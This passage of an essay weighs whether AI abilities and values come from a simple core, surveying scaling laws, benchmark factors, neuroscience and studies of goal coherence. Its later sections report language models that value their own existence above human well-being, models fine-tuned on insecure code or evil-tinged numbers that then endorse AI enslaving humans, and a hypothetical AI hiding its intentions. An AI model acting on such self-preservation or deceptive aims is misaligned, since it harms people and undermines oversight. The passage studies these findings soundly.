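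They then looked for the skills themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would push the weights in similar directions during training. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicts that plotting group size against rank on logarithmic scales should give a slope of −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The agreement is loose, because a slope of −1.24 would imply an α of 0.24, at which using ten times as many weights would remove 42% of the removable loss instead of 17%.

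Later results are mixed. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the effect of network size accurately but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with further training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same exponents from a theory in which networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues that the quanta that researchers find often don't match any skill a person would recognise, and that the model ignores how skills build on one another. The second objection matters more here, because if many skills depend on a few basic ones, the bag of heuristics has some structure.

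Some evidence supports both sudden learning and dependence between skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that were not visible in the average loss. It also cites Liu and colleagues, who found that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. These findings don't show whether sudden gains in single skills could add up to a sudden gain in overall capability.

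Researchers also use the model to reason about training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that rereading the same text doesn't supply new rare skills, so a larger network helps only to the extent that its data contain more to learn. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the model to explain why a network design that can perform more kinds of computation should scale better. These applications are useful, but they mostly assume the model is correct rather than test it.

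### The general factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) tend to do well on others, which is another argument for a simple core. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people's test scores and proposed that a single general factor explained it.

To look for such a factor, researchers make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then find the first principal component, the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. With ten benchmarks, it would account for about a tenth of the variation if the benchmarks were unrelated, and all of it if they ranked and spaced the models identically.

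Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this for 77 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Within each family of models, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used newer and more varied benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked at how the factor changes over time. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 leaderboard that included tests modelled on paid work, and a related method that measures only the variation the benchmarks share.

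| Analysis | Data | Share of variation due to the first factor | Share after removing the effect of release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 8 benchmarks | nearly 80% | – |
| Epoch AI | up to 39 benchmarks | about 50% | – |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 75% | 60% |

For people, the figure is typically 40–60%, according to Krakauer. A strong general factor in AI scores is therefore well established, though its size depends on the models and tests included.

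Part of the general factor reflects the passage of time. Suppose one team of engineers improves a company's models at law and another improves them at programming, using different data. Each new model will beat the last at both, so the scores will be highly correlated even though the two abilities are unrelated. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing its effect lowered the factor's share by 15 percentage points, but with so few models the true change could be anywhere from a slight rise to a fall of 33 points.

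Even among models released on the same day, a general factor wouldn't have to be a single mechanism. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed this out in 1916. If a mind consists of 1,000 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random half of them, any two tests share about 250 of their 500 abilities, so their scores have a correlation of 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component accounts for 55% of the variation, even though the mind has no general ability. If each test draws on 80% of the abilities, the first component accounts for 82%, about what Ruan and colleagues found. A bag of heuristics would produce a general factor in the same way, provided that benchmarks draw on overlapping sets of heuristics.

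Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, from a "contingent" world, where developers work on many separate abilities because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both, but Epoch's analysis offers slight evidence for the contingent world. The second component, though only borderline significant, distinguished Anthropic's Claude models of the time, which were good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

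Zhu also found some structure beyond a single factor. Three factors predicted a model's scores on the work-related tests slightly better than one overall index, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%. But this held only for the linear prediction methods, which fitted best; methods based on decision trees predicted better with the single index. Krakauer reports that the first component's share of the variation on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% after companies began releasing models trained to reason at length. The later figure comes from only four models, which is far too few to support a trend.

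### Hard physics and easy pictures

Current models are very broad but have some surprising gaps. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from experts in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, for under $3 each on average. It at first seemed to fail several of these, but in each case the expert's solution contained an error. The one problem it missed, which no other model solved either, was to find an equation that would produce a given curve.

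Physicists can solve these problems by adapting known techniques. One required the solver to find a published calculation for a five-dimensional black hole and redo it in four dimensions. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which is how a heuristic fails outside its range. GPT-6 Astra made the adjustment. It still solved 46 of the 50 problems without internet access, so it must also have memorised much of the literature. Memorised answers alone can't easily explain its performance, but a large stock of techniques and a reliable way of adapting them would be enough to explain it.

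In Chandra and colleagues' experience, AI agents are poor at choosing what to calculate. They struggle to replace an intractable problem with an easier one that is still interesting, and when asked for new problems they dwell on details that physicists find dull. When Chandra and colleagues wrote, agents had solved major open problems in mathematics but had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

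*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and four close variants of each question, their average fell to 86%. The best model on that measure, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

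The drop is less revealing than it looks. A model that randomly gets 3% of its answers wrong will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one model in a trial group had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. A more informative result is that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text.

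Other tests confirm that vision is a weak point. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as overall scores rose. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found that when five or more models failed the same visual task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Everyday reasoning in text is no longer as clear a weakness. Ordinary people used to beat every model on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, but the claim that they do is now crossed out on its website.

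### Which results separate the two views?

If most of a model's ability comes from a compact core, a model that can solve a problem should also solve it when it is reworded, and training in one field should help in distant ones. If a model is a bag of heuristics, small changes of wording should matter, and developers should have to train each new ability separately. Both views predict smooth scaling curves and a general factor, so neither observation helps decide between the views. The visual failures don't help much either, because a model with an excellent general method of reasoning would still miscount mugs if it received a poor description of the picture. Different models fail for the same reason, which suggests a shared fault in their training data or in how they take in images.

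Rewording problems is a better test. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gave 21 models school mathematics problems in several wordings. The median model got 94% right. But it failed at least one other version of 18% of the problems it had solved in the original wording, and solved at least one other version of 64% of those it had failed. It could evidently do the arithmetic, but the wording affected whether it succeeded. This is evidence against the model always using a single general method, but it fits Queloz and Beckmann's picture of reliable and unreliable mechanisms competing inside one model. The share of solved problems that a model failed in some other wording ranged from 8% to 82% across models, so sensitivity to wording is not a fixed property of neural networks.

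Measuring transfer between fields would be the most direct test, but there is little public evidence. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in specialised training data for particular industries, which would make most sense if skills did not transfer well, but adds that they might do this even if transfer is excellent. It suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor. However, outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data, so they can't tell what would be unusual. A developer could avoid this problem by training two copies of a model, adding data from a single field to one of them, and comparing the two on all other fields.

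## What does the brain show?

People clearly apply what they learn in one field to others, whether or not language models do. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the human brain is therefore proof that a fairly simple learner can become generally intelligent.

Byrnes's argument centres on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It contains about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and supplies most of human intelligence. Like Kosoy, he is impressed that a brain that evolved on the African savannah invented farming, computers and rockets. He also sees the cortex's uniformity as an anatomical reason to expect a simple algorithm.

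Byrnes also thinks that language models lack this "simple(ish) core", and he predicts a sudden leap in AI once someone finds it. He expected language models to remain research aids, like search engines. That prediction looks doubtful now that OpenAI's systems have written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, but his argument about the brain doesn't depend on it.

### A small genome and a large brain

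In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, meaning that its initial output is no more useful than that of a network with random weights. The regions that learn this way include the cortex, the striatum beneath it and the cerebellum at the back of the head. The genome gives them learning rules, a large-scale wiring plan and settings such as how fast each region learns, but no knowledge. The rest of the brain, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, works from birth. Learning from scratch doesn't require a single algorithm, since 50,000 patches of cortex could each run a different one and still all start out useless.

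The genome is too small to contain an adult's knowledge. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing a single bit about each one, such as whether it is strong or weak, would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times the capacity of the genome. Recording which of the brain's 86 billion neurons each synapse leads to would take about 36 more bits per synapse.

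The genome can still specify a vast number of connections if they follow a short rule, such as "connect each cell to its nearest neighbours", but it has no room to list trillions of connections that follow no rule. Much of what an adult knows, such as people's names and the layout of a town, is irregular in this way.

The sum therefore limits the learner but not the adult mind, which also contains what it has learned over a lifetime. Byrnes expects the learned part to be very messy. A brain-like AI would store, for example, the fact that tyres are usually black, with a list of exceptions, and the hard-to-describe heuristics of a charismatic salesperson. Like Sutton, he combines a simple learner with a complicated learned system.

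The limit is loose even for the learner. The genome also has to build the liver and the skeleton, so the brain's share must be well below 750 megabytes, but even a thousandth of that could be larger than the code of Karpathy's nanochat. The neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to comparing evolution to programming in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*. His objection doesn't affect the calculation, which only measures how much information DNA can carry, but the calculation gives no reason to think that the genome contains anything like a short program.

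Byrnes has a better argument for simplicity. An algorithm that evolved on the savannah yet can discover quantum mechanics must rely on very general regularities, such as that patterns recur and that things consist of other things. He doubts that an algorithm built on such broad assumptions could be very intricate. But there could be many useful assumptions of this kind, as Kosoy's critic suggested. A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* imagined something like 20 separate innovations, which would easily fit in the genome. Evolution works by small steps, so each innovation probably had to be useful before the others existed. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone took a similar middle position in a 2016 exchange, *A lightly-edited email conversation*, hoping that researchers could break the brain's computation down into a list of reasonable size.

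No single brain invented rocketry. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and each generation since has started from what earlier ones wrote down or taught. Achievements like rocketry are evidence of what very many brains can do when they share results over thousands of years, and are weaker evidence about the algorithm in any one brain.

### Columns and rewired ferrets

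The idea of a uniform cortex goes back to neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s he lowered fine electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that registers touch. When an electrode went straight down, the cells along its path responded to the same kind of stimulus, such as pressure on the skin or the movement of a joint. When it went in at a slant, the kind of stimulus the cells responded to changed every fraction of a millimetre. He concluded that the cortex consists of narrow vertical columns. In 1978 he proposed that all columns do essentially the same job, so that visual and auditory areas differ mainly in what they connect to. Nobody has worked out what that job is. Byrnes mentions dozens of conflicting theories about the cortex's six layers.

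He also cites the cortex's older regions, some of which have only three layers. The cortex changes gradually from three layers to six, with working tissue at every stage. A programmer could hardly turn a sorting program into a chess program through small changes that each left it doing something useful, but can easily add units to a neural network one at a time. The gradual change suggests that these regions all run one algorithm with different settings.

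The most famous experiments on uniformity used newborn ferrets. Signals from a ferret's ears normally pass through a relay called the auditory thalamus on their way to the auditory cortex. As *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* explains, surgeons damaged one of the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eyes and cut the relay's input from the ears. The fibres from the eyes then grew into the relay, so the auditory cortex received signals about light.

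When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex contained patches of cells that preferred lines at particular angles, arranged in a map like the one in visual cortex. The connections within the auditory cortex also looked more like those of visual cortex, although nobody had operated on the cortex itself. Researchers trained some of these ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets could still detect lights after the researchers destroyed the normal visual pathway on the rewired side, but largely lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

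The ferrets' vision was limited, however. The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer point out in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) that detecting a light doesn't require a map of angles, so the experiment didn't show that the ferrets could use theirs. The original researchers, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur, reported in 2000 that the ferrets could tell fine stripes from coarse ones using the rewired pathway, though less sharply than with a normal one, but didn't test whether they could recognise objects. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* describes some visual signals reaching the auditory cortex in ordinary ferrets, so such signals aren't entirely new to it.

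Makin and Krakauer deny that any patch of cortex can take on a new kind of computation, even early in life. Their other evidence includes a study of mice in which a stroke had destroyed the patch of cortex for one whisker. Cells that had always responded to that whisker began to respond more strongly, but neighbouring cells did not switch to it. The stronger response appeared only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers so that the mice had to rely on that one.

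They explain the ferret results by saying that auditory and visual cortex already perform similar operations on whatever input they get. This is an argument against the idea that any part of the cortex can learn anything, but it supports Mountcastle, because two areas that treat any input in much the same way are running something like the same algorithm. The experiment provides much less evidence about the areas that people use for planning or language.

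### Where the brain is not uniform

Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) contrasts the great diversity of cells in the brain with artificial neurons, which it traces to a 1943 model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in which each cell is either on or off. This diversity seems to support the bag-of-heuristics view, though that depends on where in the brain it is.

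*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases that classify cells across the whole mouse brain by which genes are active in them. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat the same cell types with modest local variation, although one researcher had once estimated that the cortex might contain 1,000 types. Most small regions of the hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, have types of their own. Chen and Macosko explain that the human cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about six million years mainly by making more copies of the same units.

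The atlases are good evidence for Byrnes's division of the brain, although Chen and Macosko's interpretation is not fully independent of his, since they use his terms for the two parts. The atlases don't prove that the cortex runs one algorithm, because two areas could wire the same cell types into different circuits, much as engineers make both processors and memory chips from transistors.

There are also clear differences within the cortex. Byrnes cites a 2016 study that distinguished 180 areas, and he accepts that layers vary in thickness and areas connect to one another systematically. He compares these differences to the settings and wiring plan of a single learning algorithm. A critic of *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay that defends a similar view, objected that specialised regions appear in mostly the same places in different people, and even in different species.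 But a uniform learner could also produce this pattern if the same inputs always arrived at the same places.

Outside the cortex, the bag-of-heuristics view fits very well, except that the heuristics come from evolution. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, often a bird of prey, because one brainstem circuit detects the shape and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. When an animal swallows, a brainstem circuit coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing. Chen and Macosko compare such circuits to tax software, in which programmers have to write out every special case.

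Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, gives innate structure a larger role than Byrnes does. In lecture slides, Zador describes the brain as "mostly prepackaged" and suggests that other animals learn about as well as people do but lack the knowledge people get from their culture. He cites Koko, a gorilla who learned about 1,000 signs but no syntax. Human brains, by contrast, have language areas in consistent places.

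Zador calls the limited capacity of DNA the genomic bottleneck, but he doesn't conclude that the brain starts out blank. In 2024 he and colleagues showed how a small genome could encode innate skills. They gave every neuron in an artificial network a label and trained a much smaller network, which acts as the genome, to predict the strength of each connection from the labels of the two neurons it joins. Some of the large networks built this way performed nearly as well before any training of their own as fully trained ones, although their "genomes" were at least hundreds of times smaller than the networks themselves. So although the genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one, it could still encode a great deal of innate ability.

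Byrnes replies that Zador's earlier work treats the brain as a whole, even though innate skills might come entirely from the brainstem. Newborns could help settle this, because on his account their cortex shouldn't do anything useful until it has learned something. He cites a 2023 review that found no cortical control of the eyes, face or limbs at birth. But he warns that such evidence is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, and a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn.

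Byrnes's best evidence for learning from scratch is probably the cerebellum, which has about 50 billion tiny cells that mix incoming signals. He thinks the exact set of signals each cell mixes is largely random. Genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in a comparable structure, which supports his view. If the mixing is random, evolution can't set in advance what a particular cell's output will mean, so the cells that receive that output have to learn what it means.

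Language is harder for Byrnes to explain. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had never encountered a grammatical language invented one together. As Byrnes argues, this shows that brains do more than imitate. But it is at least equally good evidence for Zador's view that children are born with circuits prepared for language, since a general learner would have no particular reason to invent grammar.

### Two new maps of the mouse brain

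Two large projects that published their main results in 2025 allow more direct tests. The MICrONS consortium mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses, and recorded how about 75,000 of its neurons responded while the mouse watched films. Neurons that respond to similar features are more likely to connect, both within and across layers and neighbouring visual areas. Artificial networks trained on a simple task developed a similar pattern. One would expect a general wiring rule like this from a uniform learner. But the map covers only visual areas, and because it records the wiring at one moment, it doesn't show how the connections changed as the mouse learned.

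The International Brain Laboratory recorded over 600,000 neurons across 279 brain regions in 139 mice as they turned a small wheel to report where a pattern had appeared on a screen. Signals about the pattern began in visual areas and spread, and activity related to movement and reward appeared almost everywhere. These results don't fit the view that the brain consists of isolated modules that each do one job, but they don't establish that it runs a uniform algorithm either. Regions of the midbrain and hindbrain also carried signals about the mouse's choice, and Byrnes classes most of those regions as hard-wired. Recordings alone can't show whether a region helps make the choice or only receives the result.

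### The general factor in people

The general factor in people's test scores describes differences between people, so it isn't evidence for or against a single algorithm in the cortex. If everyone's cortex ran the same algorithm equally well, the algorithm would contribute nothing to those differences, however important it was.

The correlation among people's scores on different tests also has explanations that need no single mechanism. Thomson's theory, that tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities, applies to people as well as to language models. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, in which separate abilities help one another grow. For example, a large vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. Suppose children's initial talents for two skills are unrelated but vary equally, and each point of final skill in one adds 0.3 points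 to the other. The final skills will have a correlation of 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3²), or 0.55, even though no general ability caused it. A third theory, process overlap, holds that many tests draw on the same few limited resources, such as attention, so a weakness in one resource lowers scores on all the tests that use it.

### Is the brain's learner really simpler?

A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* thought the brain looked far more complex than a language model's learning algorithm. The core of a modern language model could be explained in a 30-page guide, yet developers took many years to reach today's models. So even if the brain has a simple core, engineers might need a long time to make it work.

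Byrnes answered that people overstate the brain's complexity. Builders of a brain-like AI could ignore much of the brainstem, such as the circuits for vomiting. They may not need all of the learning system either, since some people live independently and hold down jobs without a cerebellum, and infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage. Much of the brain's remaining complexity is learned, so nobody would have to design it.

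The commenter granted some of this but still thought the parts that learn from scratch were more complex than a language model's learner, and that cutting them to the same size would greatly reduce what they could do. Nobody can settle this without a working model of the cortex. If the commenter is right, language models are better evidence for a simple learner than the brain is. Byrnes would reply that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human writing, whereas human brains had to produce the knowledge. This difference is real, though reinforcement learning has made it smaller.

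### How innate drives produce social motives

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which is hard-wired. In *Two subsystems*, he argues that people and squirrels run broadly similar learning algorithms but want different things because their brainstems reward different things. For example, a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a person's might reward winning respect. The programmers of a brain-like AI could design its steering subsystem to reward anything they liked, from a rising bank balance to a better solar cell.

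Some innate drives, such as curiosity, may be necessary for intelligence. Byrnes argues that the drives behind love, guilt and fairness are not, because high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of them and yet understand the world well. An AI would therefore not acquire them by default. He aims to find out how innate drives produce social motives in people, and use that to design a reward for AI.

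If the cortex learns from scratch, the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent "my friend is happy", so it can't connect them to a reward. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) treats this as a symbol grounding problem and sketches how innate circuits might solve it. Byrnes suggests that the brain has simple built-in detectors for other people, which respond to cues such as faces, voices and soft touch, and that these give the learning system a starting point.

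He proposes two rewards. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant for a person to think that a friend feels good and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about that person. It makes people want others to like them, and over time leads them to take pride in being honest or helpful even when nobody is watching.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers what these rewards would do in a very powerful AI. An AI with only Sympathy Reward might maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Approval Reward should counteract this by making the AI respect what people want, but it could also fail. People are honest partly because they might get caught lying, and a superintelligent AI might not have to worry about that. The AI might also feel sympathy for teddy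 bears, or none for people. Byrnes tentatively favours an AI that takes pride in finding and telling the truth, but he regards writing a suitable reward as an unsolved problem.

Byrnes accepts that an AI's learned values will be complicated and tries to shape them through a much smaller reward function. Shard theory has a similar aim, but Byrnes looks for the reward function in human neuroscience. His division of the brain gives him some hope, because researchers can study the steering system without first working out how the cortex learns. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* argues on these grounds that wiring maps would help with alignment more than with building powerful AI, since they should reveal more about the brain's reward system than about its learning algorithm. For this purpose, a map of the hypothalamus would be more useful than MICrONS's map of visual cortex.

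## Do goals become more coherent as capability grows?

Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to learn complicated values, but that leaves open how consistently it would pursue them. An AI with coherent but wrong goals would keep pursuing them, work around obstacles and hide its intentions if that helped. An incoherent AI could also do great harm, but its failures would be more like industrial accidents. Backups and double checks work well against accidents but much less well against an opponent looking for a way past them.

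Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that fears of misaligned AI rest on the assumption of "supercoherence", meaning that a superintelligent AI would pursue its goals far more consistently than people do. He pointed out that people are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they are a "hot mess" of changing and self-defeating aims. He also asked separate groups of people to rank AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by either intelligence or coherence. Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. These rankings were only impressions, and a company may look less coherent than a thermostat because it has more aims, even if it pursues them skilfully.

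### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced impressions with a measurement. They gave AI models the same question at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Their main measure is

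error-incoherence = variance / error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes are all inconsistent.

Suppose two models write a program that has to pass ten tests, and each passes six on average. The first always passes the same six and fails the other four. Its error is 0.4, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second has a 60% chance of passing each test. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, its average on every test is 0.6, which gives a squared bias of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Its error is also 0.4, but its error-incoherence is 0.24/0.4 = 0.6.

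Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every case, error-incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Those questions are usually harder, so they also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both halves.

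Model size had a less regular effect. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between a model's intelligence and the incoherence of its errors "inconsistent" in a summary they revised after criticism.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, which moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the transformers got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so the models learned where to go sooner than how to get there reliably. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry,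 and the plant melts down. They still worry about goals that developers train into a system by mistake, which their experiments were not designed to detect.

### Does a varying answer mean a varying goal?

Critics doubted that this measure has much to do with goals. A student who badly wants to pass an exam will guess when a question is too hard, and might guess differently on another day while wanting to pass just as much. A good poker player varies their play on purpose, since a predictable player is easy to beat. By this measure, a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent.

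Error-incoherence can also rise when a model improves. If the second model in the example starts passing each test 90% of the time, its error falls from 0.4 to 0.1, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9. An AI that rarely errs could therefore be very effective at pursuing a bad goal, even if nearly all its remaining errors were random. Developers are working hard to make models reliable on long tasks, which reduces total error regardless of how much of it is random.

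Another objection is that the questions themselves could make long attempts vary more than short ones, whatever the model is like. For some questions, a long argument may be able to make several answers plausible, while a short argument can do so for only one or two.

The most important limitation is that most of the tests had known right answers. Hägele and colleagues needed these to calculate bias, but they acknowledge that this limits what they can measure about hidden or open-ended goals. An AI that answered correctly while waiting for an opportunity to do something else would show little bias or variance. The results are therefore weak evidence about the goals a much more capable system would have, but good evidence that current models often fail inconsistently on long tasks, and that averaging several attempts would help where actions can be undone.

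### Preferences that fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models directly about their preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then showed each model pairs of descriptions and asked which event it would prefer.

If a model's preferences are coherent, a utility function should predict its choices. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency, and fitted both to the answers with the formula

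P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. For example, if the average utilities differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, which a money pump exploits. Random choices would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three options, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues infer that value systems emerge as models grow. They consider some of these values alarming, because they found cases in which models valued their own existence above human well-being.

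Such preferences may shift with wording, as success at school mathematics problems does. Mazeika and colleagues accept that judgements vary with framing, so they asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. This cancels out any bias towards the option in a particular position, but it also hides how much that bias affected the answers. A model that always chose the first option would appear to have no preference, although each of its answers was decisive. The utilities therefore describe an average over several versions of a question, while an AI in use usually gets only one version of a request. Larger models did answer more consistently across versions, which suggests that the improvement in coherence is more than a product of averaging.

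A simple system can also make consistent choices. If it scores each outcome separately and picks the one with the higher score, it will never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model could learn such scores from ordinary text, which shows roughly how good or bad people consider most events. It wouldn't need to plan or act to bring about the outcomes it prefers. *Utility Engineering* is therefore better evidence that large models contain a consistent scale of value than that they pursue what ranks highest on it. This is compatible with *The Hot Mess of AI*, since a model could rank outcomes consistently in one-letter answers and still act incoherently in a task that takes hundreds of steps.

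### One narrow fault, many kinds of bad behaviour

Experiments that change a model's behaviour give a better idea of how its motives fit together. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to assert that AI should enslave humans, praise Nazi ideology and give dangerous advice in response to harmless questions. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none before the training. For the more capable GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

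The model usually still refused openly harmful requests, so it hadn't simply lost its safety training. Models trained to comply with such requests did not show the same broad change, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intention the code implies matters more than the code itself. They also trained GPT-4o on number sequences produced by a model that had been told to be evil. These sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. This training also caused broad misalignment, mostly when the test questions were formatted like the training data.

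Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. They also got it with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A grader supplies only a score, so it gives the model little information about how a villain talks. They took this as a sign that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. Some of the reasoning models also wrote that they were playing a "bad boy" character.

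### Why learn the broad lesson?

A model trained to write flawed code could satisfy its training just as well by changing nothing else. One explanation for why its behaviour changes more broadly is that the broad lesson is easier to learn. If the network already represents whether a speaker is careful or malicious, as it must to predict the dialogue in novels, training can produce flawed code by making the speaker more malicious in general. The narrow lesson needs the same change plus a condition that limits it to code. A learner with a bias towards simplicity would tend to find the unconditional version first.

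The evidence for this is mostly indirect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a search through 29 learning-rate schedules. None let the model learn the narrow task at least as well while staying better aligned elsewhere. The search covered one model and one subject, so it shows only that the narrow lesson is hard to teach by adjusting the learning rate. Other methods might still work.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the representation exists before the bad training. Nadaf had the open model Qwen2.5-14B read identical answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were the same, the difference in the model's internal state reflected how the model represented the speaker. These differences gave a few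 directions in the internal state for each of four subjects, including medicine and code, and the directions for different subjects overlapped hundreds of times more than random directions would.

Nadaf then trained the model on bad advice while continually removing these directions from its internal state. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, which had not been trained on bad advice, raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to as much as 45.4%. This is strong evidence that the directions help cause the behaviour, though it comes from one model.

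Removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give. That would make sense if giving reckless advice on one subject is one way of being a reckless character, but Nadaf notes that the measurements can't establish this. Flawed code with an educational purpose also caused at least as much misalignment in this model as flawed code without one, which fits less well with the idea that intention is important.

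### Is there a compact core of character?

Wang and colleagues looked for the shared cause with a sparse autoencoder. They found ten features, out of 2.1 million, that controlled misalignment especially well. One, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. It seems remarkable that so few features can affect answers about cars, politics and money at once, because if values were a bag of unrelated rules, each would need its own adjustment.

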